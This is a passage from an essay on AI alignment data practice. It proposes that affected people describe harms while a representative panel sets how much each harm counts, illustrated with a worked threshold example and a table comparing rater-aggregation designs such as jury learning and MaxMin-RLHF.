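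Someone still has to choose the weights, and one proposal is to have affected people identify and describe harms while a representative body decides how much each harm should count. Courts divide the work in a similar way, with victims testifying and jurors deciding what to make of the testimony. A juror in Ghislaine Maxwell's trial in effect did both when he told the other jurors about his own abuse.

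Harding's view that research should draw its questions, but not its answers, from marginalized lives fits the first half of the proposal, and Mansbridge's distinction between deliberating and voting fits both halves. Developers have also tried something like each half separately, in *STELA*'s group discussions and *Collective Constitutional AI*'s public vote. Gordon and colleagues imagine a news site whose members try out different juries and agree to reserve four of the 12 seats for the group that an article concerns, so the whole community decides how much influence affected people get.

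In a hypothetical example, the developer shows the interview answer to 20 disabled people, who rate it privately, and 12 call the remark harmful. The group then discusses it and describes the low expectations it implies, noting an exception for users who ask for encouragement. The eight who didn't object explain why, so that the description doesn't make the group look unanimous. Wu and Bodhwani found no eligible work that tested whether a model covers the range of opinions within a subgroup, so there is little research to help check for this.

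Next, 200 people who mirror the country's adults read the description, the dissent and both versions of the answer. They don't vote on whether the remark hurts disabled people. Each decides privately how many times worse it is to hurt a user than to remove a friendly phrase needlessly. Call the median answer k. If the remark would hurt a share p of the disabled users who receive it, removing it is better when

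p × k > 1 − p, or p > 1 / (1 + k)

If k is 3, the developer should remove any remark that would hurt more than 25% of those users. The estimate for this remark is 60%. With only 20 raters, the true figure could be anywhere from about 39% to 81%, but that whole range is above 25%, so the sample is large enough for this decision. A remark that hurts 10% would stay unless k were above 9.

Finally, the developer turns the decision into a written rule for an AI grader. Disabled raters check a sample of the results, in case the grader has begun to remove all encouragement.

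This process uses affected people's knowledge without giving anyone extra votes, which avoids the objection from equal standing. It could still fail if the representative body ignores what it reads. A developer could check for this by showing all 200 people the two answers but giving only half of them the description. If both halves choose the same k, the description probably isn't influencing them. The developer also decides which answers enter the process, so it could keep awkward ones out.

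### How the designs compare

| Design | What it preserves | Data it needs | Who sets the weights | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jury learning | Individual opinions, as predictions | Many raters' histories and backgrounds | The developer, through the seats | Wrong predictions about people it barely knows |
| MaxMin-RLHF | The interests of the worst-off group | Enough comparisons from every group, on a common scale | The formula, once the groups are set | A tiny or badly measured group controls the result |
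| STAR | Affected raters' judgments and reasons | Raters from each targeted group | The developer, through the matching | No voice for others whom the rule affects |
| Venire | Disagreement among moderators | Each moderator's past decisions | The panel's members, by equal votes | No panel when the whole team has the same blind spot |
| Rater group by target group | Differences between groups | Raters' groups and each text's target | The developer, after training | Individuals disappear into group predictions |
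| Describing, then weighing | Affected people's reasons and the public's priorities | A small affected group and a representative panel | The representative panel | The panel ignores the description, or the developer withholds cases |

A developer could combine several of these designs. A tool like Venire could pick out likely disputes, and matched raters could explain them. A representative panel could then decide how to allocate the seats in jury learning or the weights in Gupta and colleagues' model, since both methods let a developer change whose opinion counts without collecting new ratings.
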